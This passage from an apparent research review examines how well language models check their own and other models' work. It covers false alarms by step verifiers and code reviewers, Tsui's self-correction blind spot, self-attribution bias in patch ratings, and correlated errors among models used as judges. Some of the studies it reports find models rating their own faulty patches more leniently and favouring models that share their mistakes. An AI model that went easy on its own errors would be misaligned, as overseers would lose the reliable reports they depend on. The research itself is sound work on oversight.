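The closest results disagree on whether self-critique raises more false alarms. CriticGPT hallucinated fewer bugs in ChatGPT's code than ChatGPT did, but all the programs had known bugs, so the result doesn't cover false alarms on correct programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly rejected a smaller share of its own correct steps than of GPT-5's, though GPT-5's steps may have been harder to follow. Xu and colleagues compared a joint model with separate PRMs on the same solutions, but their F1 score combines false alarms with missed errors.

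OpenAI's deployed reviewer provides some indirect evidence, because the same underlying model also writes code. Developers changed the code after 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of those on pull requests written by people. The lower rate for Codex may mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on its own code, but the two kinds of pull request differ in other ways, and developers may respond differently to criticism of code they didn't write. The reviewer can also run the code, so this isn't pure self-critique. Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean direct measurement of whether the model is more lenient with its own work.

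### Thresholds, execution and second checks

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make a checker report fewer errors. For a PRM, this means lowering the cut-off. OpenAI adjusted CriticGPT's search for the same purpose, and developers can instruct the newer code reviewer to mention only severe problems it is sure about.

A better cut-off helps only as far as the scores separate good steps from bad ones. With the best cut-off for OlympiadBench instead of the one chosen on grade-school problems, Skywork-PRM-7B would raise 47 false alarms in the example rather than 61, but it would still locate only about 2 of the 10 errors. That is slightly more than with the grade-school cut-off, probably because it would less often flag a correct step ahead of the real error. The best cut-off here is the one with the highest F1, so a user who expects few faulty solutions would want an even lower one,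 although the PRM would then miss more errors.

Running the code can reduce both missed errors and false alarms because it gives the reviewer new information. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 see the whole codebase and run programs, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports a further improvement from training GPT-5 for code review. Experienced engineers who rated comments on open-source projects found that those of the trained model, GPT-5-Codex, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant. In a test on known bugs, a small reasoning budget found many of the serious ones, and a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms.

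Sunkaraneni and colleagues also found that a model chose between patches better when it could see more of the project. They kept the set of patches fixed and changed only what the model could see. Access to the codebase raised the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6%, though each judgement took much longer. Because the experiments measured patch selection, they don't directly show that false alarms fell.

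Running code can show that a supposed crash doesn't happen, but not whether an unusual design was deliberate. Deliberate design was the most common reason developers gave for rejecting comments in Cynthia and colleagues' sample. A project's written guidelines are more likely to help in those cases, and OpenAI's reviewer can follow them. Execution also can't check most proofs in ordinary language, because they can't be run.

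Checking each reported error a second time works for text as well as code. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verification, for example, tests whether the reported problems exist. A second check reduces false alarms but misses more errors, the opposite of rejecting work when any check reports an error. With the earlier numbers (b = 0.5 and g = 0.04), rejecting a solution if either of two independent checks reports an error would catch 7.5 of the 10 bad solutions and reject 7.1 of the 90 good ones. Rejecting it only if both report an error would catch 2.5 of the bad solutions and reject 0.1 of the good ones.

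In practice the second check could lose fewer real errors, because it only has to judge one specific claim rather than search the whole solution. Suppose it confirmed 90% of real errors and 20% of false alarms. In the example, the PRM trained on human labels would then report 3.2 real errors instead of 3.6, and 2.3 false alarms instead of 11.4. These rates are hypothetical, and they will be hard to reach if the second checker makes the same mistakes as the first. For example, a model that wrongly treats an identity as false may flag a correct use of it and then confirm the flag.

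## The same error shown as the model's own or as someone else's

A separate critic was trained differently from the generator and also didn't write the work. To test whether authorship alone matters, researchers can show a model the same error once as its own and once as someone else's. Tsui did this in *Self-Correction Bench* with 14 open models that answered without a long chain of thought.

### The blind spot

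Tsui tests internal errors by writing a mistake into the model's own turn and letting the model continue, and external errors by putting the same text in the user's message for the model to answer. In one of the simplest items, the question is 1 + 1 and the given answer is 3. A model stopped after "The answer is 3" when the sentence was in its own turn, but replied that the answer is 2 when the sentence was in the user's message.

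Another model judges whether the response reaches the right final answer. The blind spot compares the two accuracies:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on internal errors / accuracy on external errors)

One model in the study reached the right answer for 36.3% of internal errors and 55.6% of external ones, so its blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556, or 0.347. A value of 0 means the model recovers equally often from both kinds of error, and a value of 1 means it never recovers from internal errors. A negative value means it does better with internal errors. Because the measure is based on a ratio, a model can have a large blind spot while being poor at both tasks. Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 0.889 on the hardest of the three datasets, where it recovered from only 18.1% of external errors.

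The table shows the average accuracy of the 14 models. Its last column gives their accuracy on internal errors when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake.

| Dataset | Source of the errors | Items | Internal | External | Internal, with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | Trivial questions with an answer that is off by one or reversed | 286 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | Grade-school problems in which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error | 1,313 | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
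| PRM800K-SC | Competition problems with errors that another model made naturally | 448 | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. The averages in the table imply about 45%, 79% and 68% for the three datasets, and individual models vary much more, although Tsui describes the blind spot as consistent across models and levels of difficulty. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of internal errors and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, also showed the effect, correcting 99.7% of the trivial errors in a user's message but only 42.7% in its own turn. Outside mathematics, the blind spot averaged 62.8% across four models on errors in logic and object tracking from Tyen and colleagues' traces.

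Missing knowledge can't explain a failure on an error that the same model fixes in a user's message.

### Evidence about the cause

Tsui looked for an explanation in the training data by counting phrases such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In four common datasets of ordinary training conversations, the median response contained none of these phrases, and the 95th percentile was one. In two large datasets of solutions by reasoning models, the median solutions contained 30 and 170. Those solutions are much longer, which accounts for some of the difference.

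Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. The models could evidently correct many of these errors once something prompted them to reconsider. "Wait" is also a strong hint, though, because it usually comes before a correction in ordinary writing. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the test doesn't measure how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer. GPT-3.5 often did so when Huang and colleagues asked it to review its work.

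Tsui also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that include error correction, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0% on average. The worked example above shows this fine-tuned model on GSM8K-SC, where its blind spot was 0.971 before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on internal errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while its accuracy on external errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The fall in external accuracy makes the blind spot look slightly smaller, but if external accuracy had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would still have dropped to 0.443. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned the habit of correcting itself more than it learned new mathematics.

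A third experiment changed the model's internal state directly. Tsui recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) at the last token of each error, then averaged the difference between the internal and external conditions to get a direction associated with conversational role. Subtracting a multiple of this direction while the model processes an internal error moves the model towards the state it would be in if the user had written the error. On GSM8K-SC, subtracting a moderate multiple raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while an equally large change in a random direction left it at 1.9%. The direction came from GSM8K-SC but also worked on competition problems.

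The direction explains only part of the gap. Even the strongest push of the activations along it left Llama's accuracy on its own errors at 31.4%, less than half its accuracy on external errors. Adding "Wait" barely moves the activations in this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way. Tsui ran these experiments on only two models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Reasoning models have a small or even negative blind spot. On GSM8K-SC, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning recovered from 91.6% of internal errors and 88.9% of external ones. Models that can switch reasoning on and off allow a cleaner comparison because the weights stay the same. On internal errors, Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% with reasoning off, 84.3% with it on, and 86.8% with it off and "Wait" added. However, the extra reasoning may help by letting the model solve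 the problem again, and the score doesn't require it to notice the error.

### The models' natural errors

The 64.5% average comes from errors that the tested models did not make. Tsui also used ProcessBench and RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, to collect natural errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected. The blind-spot formula is uninformative for these errors because accuracy on the internal errors is zero by definition, and the blind spot would therefore be 1 for any model that corrected even one external error. Tsui instead put each error in a user's message and measured how often the model that had made it now reached the right answer.

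It did so for only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and the source. Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 9.9% of its own ProcessBench errors, compared with 65.2% of the errors that GPT-4.1 inserted in GSM8K-SC. Leaving out the Olympiad problems raised the 9.9% to only 12.4%. A model's natural errors tend to come from problems it finds hard, whereas an inserted error can be in the solution to a problem the model would have solved easily.

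Tsui treats the 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. For the other 90% or so, the model may lack the knowledge to correct the error, or it may have the knowledge but not use it because the user's message doesn't ask for a check. An explicit request to review, or more time to reason, might lead to more corrections.

Even the lower bound is a little uncertain, because some of the recoveries could come from having another try. Models sometimes get a problem right on a second attempt regardless of who appears to have made the first. Tsui set the internal success rate to zero without rerunning the models on the same errors placed in the models' own turn. The numbers are also small, since 4.3% is about six of 138 errors.

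### Continuing a text is different from reviewing it

*Self-Correction Bench* measures whether a model corrects its own error without being asked to review it. In the 1 + 1 example, when the error is in the model's own turn, that turn already looks finished, so the model would naturally stop there. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to respond to a false statement. The two conditions therefore differ in what the model has to do next as well as in who appears to have made the error.

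The design also can't separate the effect of role from that of turn position, and it scores final answers rather than whether the model locates the error. The 64.5% figure is therefore good evidence that models often don't fix correctable errors while writing, but it doesn't estimate how many they would miss if asked to check.

### A mathematical account that doesn't fit the evidence

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from the way small disturbances spread through a model. They multiply together the effects that a disturbance has on the model's internal state at each successive token. The spectral radius of the result, ρ, indicates whether repeating the process would make a disturbance grow (above 1) or die away (below 1). They claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at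 least 1. They also claim that a word such as "Wait", whose strength κ lies between 0 and 1, triggers correction exactly when

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, a word such as "Wait" needs a strength above one-third. But Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ at 1.31 for Llama 3 8B, which makes the threshold −0.13. Every possible word passes, so the rule can't be used to separate effective words from ineffective ones in the models that are supposed to have a blind spot. They acknowledge this and say that training must first lower ρ, yet "Wait" worked in Tsui's models without training. To explain that result, they use a ρ of 0.95, at which their theory predicts no blind spot to remove.

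The proof also has a gap, because its calculation shows that κ must be below the threshold but the theorem states that it must be above. A more basic problem is that the argument treats an external error as words in the prompt and an internal error as a disturbance in the model's state, while in both of Tsui's conditions the error is words that the model reads. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions match measured blind spots to within 3.2%, but the theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, and the percentages come from a line fitted to the data. The theory gives no good reason to prefer one explanation of the blind spot over another.

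### Asking for a review

Chen and colleagues' test is closer to self-critique because they tell the model to audit its reasoning and correct any intermediate result that looks wrong. They insert a false claim into the model's earlier thoughts, then repeat the claim elsewhere before asking for the audit. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-72B on 30 arithmetic problems where it had failed to correct the error unprompted.

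| Where the claim appears again | Model names and rejects it | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (only in the earlier thoughts) | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| User's message | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Tool's output | 43.3% | 76.7% |
| Memory record | 70.0% | 80.0% |

Repeating the claim inside the model's own thoughts, at the same late position, raised the first figure only to 23.3%, so repetition and position explain little of the effect. This control is an advantage over Tsui's design. At least one change of role produced a significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

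Apparent authorship isn't the whole explanation either. Putting plain brackets around the repeated claim, with no role attached, raised the rate to 33.3%. A system message with a meaningless tag did no better, at 30.0%, so the word "memory" itself seems to matter. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model needs a claim to be set apart as something it can refer to. This problem is different from leniency, and marking off the steps of a solution might be enough to reduce it.

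The final answers hardly changed. Qwen already solved 76.7% of the problems when the claim appeared only in its own thoughts, and none of the differences was significant. It often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong one, so not mentioning the error doesn't mean it accepted it. In another test, on problems Qwen had previously solved, it adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own thoughts and at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from an outside source. Placement can evidently affect answers too, though it is unclear why the effect was so much larger in this test.

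In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate software patches that models had actually written. The rating took place either in a new conversation where the user supplied the patch or as a follow-up to the turn in which the model wrote it. Running the project's tests showed which patches worked. They measured the chance that a working patch got a higher rating than a faulty one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

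When GPT-5 rated its own patches, this chance was 0.99 if the user supplied the patch, 0.92 if the patch was in GPT-5's previous turn, and 0.89 if GPT-5 wrote and rated it in a single response. The chance fell mainly because GPT-5 rated faulty patches higher. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them itself. The effect was strongest when a model's own work appeared in its own turn, and longer reasoning did not reliably remove it.

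This is better evidence of leniency than the blind spot, because the errors are natural and the model is reviewing in every condition. GPT-5 could tell good patches from bad almost perfectly, so it failed to use knowledge it had. The ratings don't show whether it could have located each bug.

Naming the author had a much smaller effect. When Khullar and colleagues kept an insecure patch in the user's message and varied only its stated author, a model's average ratings typically changed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

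Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, report a clearer effect of naming the author. Ten models rated sets of story ingredients labelled either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. All ten gave higher ratings to sets labelled as their own, by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, and the true author made no detectable difference. A shift of 0.43 points is modest and would be easy to miss in a smaller experiment, so the two results are closer than they sound.

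Most of the ten judges also rated work labelled as another model's lower than the same work with no label. If critics do this when looking for errors, telling a model that someone else wrote a solution could make it harsher without making it more accurate, so it would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. But choosing story ingredients is a matter of taste, with no errors to find. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall ratings by about 0.2 points out of ten and slightly lowered ratings for feasibility.

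*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) used drafts that each broke an instruction, for example by leaving out a required keyword. A program confirmed each fault and confirmed that the proposed edit would fix it. In a pilot that changed only the stated author, two models accepted 44.3% of the fixes when told the draft was one "you wrote" and 43.5% when told it was by another AI model. The pilot used only 11 drafts, so a difference of several points either way could have gone unnoticed.

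In their main experiment, models judged fixes to drafts they had actually written, in the same conversation. Across 85 drafts by four models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the fixes and other models rejected 20.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Models therefore don't seem especially reluctant to accept a good correction to their own work. Judging a fix is much easier than self-critique, though, because someone else has already found the fault.

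None of these experiments changes only the stated author and then scores whether the reviewer locates an error. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) scores location but changes more than the stated author. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were then inserted into each. The same model reviewed them either with the full history of the session in which it wrote them or in a new session with only the finished text.

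| Review | Inserted errors found | Comments that matched an inserted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| Fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| Second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |

The fresh session's lead over a single review in the same session is not significant. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage, but Song later excluded one same-session run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The fresh session beat a second review in the same session. A larger share of its comments matched an inserted error than in either same-session review, so starting a new session may do more to reduce irrelevant comments than to find more errors. Some of the unmatched comments may have described real problems that nobody had inserted.

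## Checkers that share the author's mistakes

Tsui measured the 64.5% blind spot by showing the same model the same error in different places in the conversation. But a checker may also miss an error because it would have made the same one itself, in which case a different checker might do better.

Suppose an author model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly. Two other models, each of which would also get 80 right, check its work by solving every problem themselves and rejecting any answer that differs from their own. One checker is similar to the author and fails on 18 of the 20 problems the author got wrong, plus two that the author got right. The other checker's failures are unrelated to the author's, so it fails on 4 of the 20 problems the author got wrong and 16 of the 80 it got right. For simplicity, assume that two models that fail on the same problem always give the same wrong answer.

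| | Similar checker | Unrelated checker |
|---|---|---|
| Problems it can solve, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Author's errors caught, out of 20 | 2 | 16 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 80 | 2 | 16 |
| Error consistency with the author | 0.875 | 0 |

The unrelated checker catches eight times as many errors but also raises eight times as many false alarms. A different checker is therefore not necessarily better, unless it can test an answer without solving the whole problem.

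Error consistency, in the last row, is a standard measure of how far two models fail on the same problems:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models agree on a problem if both get it right or both get it wrong. Unrelated models with 80% accuracy would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of problems. The similar checker agrees with the author on 96%, so its error consistency is (0.96 − 0.68)/0.32, or 0.875. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement. This matters because a checker that reaches a different wrong answer still has a reason to reject the author's.

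### How often models make the same mistake

Language models make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

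Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Faults in the answer key may explain some of this similarity, since good models would agree on the right answer to a mislabelled question and all be marked wrong. Company names are also an imperfect guide to a model's origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

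Adding more models doesn't necessarily remove shared mistakes. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed on 160 of about 12,000 questions, and on seven of those questions at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer from nine wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5%.

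Shared mistakes also affect how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 models. All nine judges accepted more answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation remained after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

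### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues compared self-checking with checking by other models from the same family and from different families. They used 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks, which included Sudoku, competition mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. The prompt always described the answer as a student's, so any leniency towards a model's own answers could come only from their familiar style or reasoning.

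The main measure is verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision here is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Precision is 54/74, or 73.0%, a gain of 13.0 percentage points over the solver's 60%. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero, even when the solver is so accurate that nearly all the verifier's verdicts are correct.

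Lu and colleagues use the gain to predict how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. The prediction tracked the real improvement well across 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per problem, but it can overstate the benefit. If the solver in the example nearly always fails on the same 40 problems, retrying mostly produces more wrong answers for the verifier to accept, and accuracy stays close to 60%. The 73.0% would then be the accuracy of only the answers accepted at the first attempt.

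Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. More accurate models also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

Part of the difference in gain comes from how accurate the solver already is. The verifier in the example accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. With a solver that is right 95% of the time, the same rates give a precision of 97.2%, a gain of only 2.2 points. A strong model checking itself is always checking a strong solver, while the models it checks from other families include weaker ones.

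The share of wrong answers accepted avoids this arithmetic, but checkers may still accept a larger share of a strong model's wrong answers because its errors are subtler. Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors most easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest author of the three.

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the text of two models' solutions was. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own, and the gain from verification fell. Within families, false acceptance also rose with similarity, but the gain showed no clear trend. Shared mistakes would produce this rise in false acceptance, but two strong models may also write similar solutions just because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues controlled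 for accuracy, so their result is stronger on this point.

The family labels are also imprecise. The four models in the DeepSeek family are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so some cross-family checks involve models with a common origin. If shared origin matters, this overlap should make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

### Why reasoning training lowers the gain from self-checking

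Lu and colleagues compared base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with their post-trained versions. They found that post-training for reasoning made models accept more of their own wrong answers and lowered the gain from self-checking, but raised the gain from checking answers from other model families. Post-training also increased solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3, which leaves less room for self-checking to raise accuracy further.

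The researchers suggest another reason is that reasoning models have already checked their work by the time they answer. They found phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The phrases show only that a model wrote something that looks like a check, not that it found any errors.

If the checks do work, they would also explain the higher rate of false acceptance. A model that corrects every error it can detect while solving leaves only those it can't detect, so it would catch few of them by checking again. A different model might still catch many. Reasoning models can therefore gain little from self-checking even if they check well, and a checker with different weaknesses is most useful for the errors that remain.

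Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions that depend on factual knowledge. A model can test a proposed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

These results cover verdicts on whole answers, so they don't show whether similar checkers also misidentify the faulty step more often. The verifiers were general models following a prompt, without special training as critics. The researchers also discarded outputs with no final answer in the required format. Because outputs were capped at 8,192 tokens, this rule may have removed some of the hardest problems for models that reason at length.

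### Own errors in medical images

A better test of whether models are especially likely to overlook their own errors is to give every checker the same wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether it contains an abnormality.

When the models checked their own answers in a new conversation, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. The researchers then had every model judge all 20,394 wrong answers from the six models, without saying which model had written them. Their statistical analysis separated the effect of the checker and the author being the same model from how readily each checker accepts wrong answers in general and how convincing each author's errors are. Lu and colleagues' averages can't isolate this effect.

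All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. If a checker had a 60% chance of accepting an error from another model, its chance of accepting the same error from itself would be 78% at the lowest ratio and 93% at the highest.

This could reflect a general preference for the model's own answers, so Jin and colleagues ran a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. The 7.1-point difference is statistically significant overall, but three of the six models showed little or no such difference.

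The 10.5 points could arise without favouritism. A checker that solves the question again and compares the results will tend to accept its own answers, right or wrong, because it usually reaches the same ones again. It will also reject another model's right answer whenever it can't find that answer itself.

The researchers' next experiment suggests that this happens often. They hid the wrong answer and had the model answer the question again. In 79.0% of cases it gave the same answer or one compatible with the same error, and by a stricter count only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. Because the model couldn't see the earlier answer, leniency towards it can't explain these errors. They seem to come from how the model interprets the image or from its medical knowledge, and starting a new conversation doesn't change either.

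The model could still catch some of these errors. In MirageCheck, the same model turns the disagreement between two possible answers into a narrow question about the image, then answers that question without seeing either answer. Averaged over the models and datasets, this reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 73% to 40%, but the published averages imply that the share of right answers accepted also fell, from 84% to 62%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on right and wrong answers, rose only from 55.5% to 61.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

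The models in this study have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and many of the questions depend on a single detail of an image. A long proof gives a checker more evidence of an error, because the error may contradict an earlier line, so the size of the effect may be quite different for mathematics or code.

### Trained checkers and different authors

None of these checkers was trained to critique. If a trained critic from another company beats a model at checking that model's work, either the training or the different origin could explain the result. CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT, which shows that a critic can improve without a different origin. But its published results cover only ChatGPT's own code, so they don't show whether it would have found more errors in code from another source.

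Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, come closest to separating the two. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether an answer to a general-knowledge question is correct. They trained one version of each model on Qwen's labelled answers and another on Llama's, with close to 10,000 examples for each. They tested each version on new answers from the model whose answers it had trained on. The table gives the chance that a checker scores a right answer above a wrong one.

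| Trained checker | Qwen's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better checker whichever model wrote the answer, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that a checker's strength matters more than whether it wrote the answer itself. Who wrote the answer may still have a small effect. The two cases in which a model checked its own answers average 0.813, and the two in which it checked the other model's answers average 0.830. Each average includes each model once as checker and once as writer, so general differences in ability largely cancel out. The same calculation for two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, gives 0.783 and 0.797.

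The pattern reverses when the checker sees only the question and predicts whether the author will get it right. For the larger pair, the averages are then 0.755 for a model's own answers and 0.743 for the other's. A model may be slightly better at predicting which questions it will get wrong itself, but lose that advantage once it sees an answer it judges to be correct. Differences this small could also be due to chance.

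Other evidence supports such an advantage, at least for facts. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, using either its own internal state as it reads the question or another model's. Overall, the other model's state was usually about as informative, partly because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions that only one of two models got right, the answering model's own state was about 5% more informative for factual recall, but no more informative for mathematics. A separate checker for mathematics therefore seems to lose little by having no access to the author's internal state.

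Training a checker on answers from many models helped more than training it only on answers from the model it was checking. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers from eight models, including itself. It then judged 83.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers correctly, compared with 81.4% for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. It was also slightly more accurate on answers from Phi-3-mini, which were not in its training data, than a version trained specifically on them (80.0% against 78.7%). The version trained on eight models had about eight times as much training data, so the variety of models may not explain its higher accuracy.

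Trained critics can also help authors they did not train with. *Critique-RL* tested a critic built from Qwen2.5-7B on answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its critiques raised the author's accuracy from 84.6% to 86.6% on competition mathematics and from 21.6% to 30.4% on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems. Only 51.1% of the critic's verdicts on TheoremQA were correct, although rejecting every answer would have been correct about 78% of the time. The author is also a Qwen model, so the result is weak evidence that the critic would help authors from other model families.

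No published study seems to have tested a critic or PRM that locates errors on both its own base model's mistakes and those of an unrelated, equally able model. The experiment would need two such models, A and B, each in two versions: one only prompted to find errors, and one trained on the same marked solutions by other authors. All four checkers would then look for natural errors in solutions by the original A and B. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

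| Checker | Errors located in A's solutions | Errors located in B's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| A, prompted | 30% | 45% |
| B, prompted | 45% | 30% |
| A, trained | 50% | 65% |
| B, trained | 65% | 50% |

In this example, training adds 20 points regardless of which model wrote the solution, and checking the other model's solutions adds 15 points with or without training. If the trained checkers instead scored 65% in all four cases, training would have removed the disadvantage of checking their own model's work. If they scored 30% on their own model's errors and 65% on the other's, training would have helped only with the other model's errors, which would suggest that the remaining errors come from knowledge the two versions share. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, because the unrelated checker in the opening example caught more errors partly by rejecting more answers.

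A rough version of this test would split the PRMs' ProcessBench results by the model family that wrote each solution. Zheng and colleagues tested PRMs built on both of those families, Qwen and Llama, so the split would show whether PRMs built on Qwen do relatively worse on Qwen's errors, and those built on Llama on Llama's. The PRMs also differ in their training data, but a general difference in quality would affect results on both families' solutions and largely cancel out, as it does in the comparison of Qwen and Llama above.
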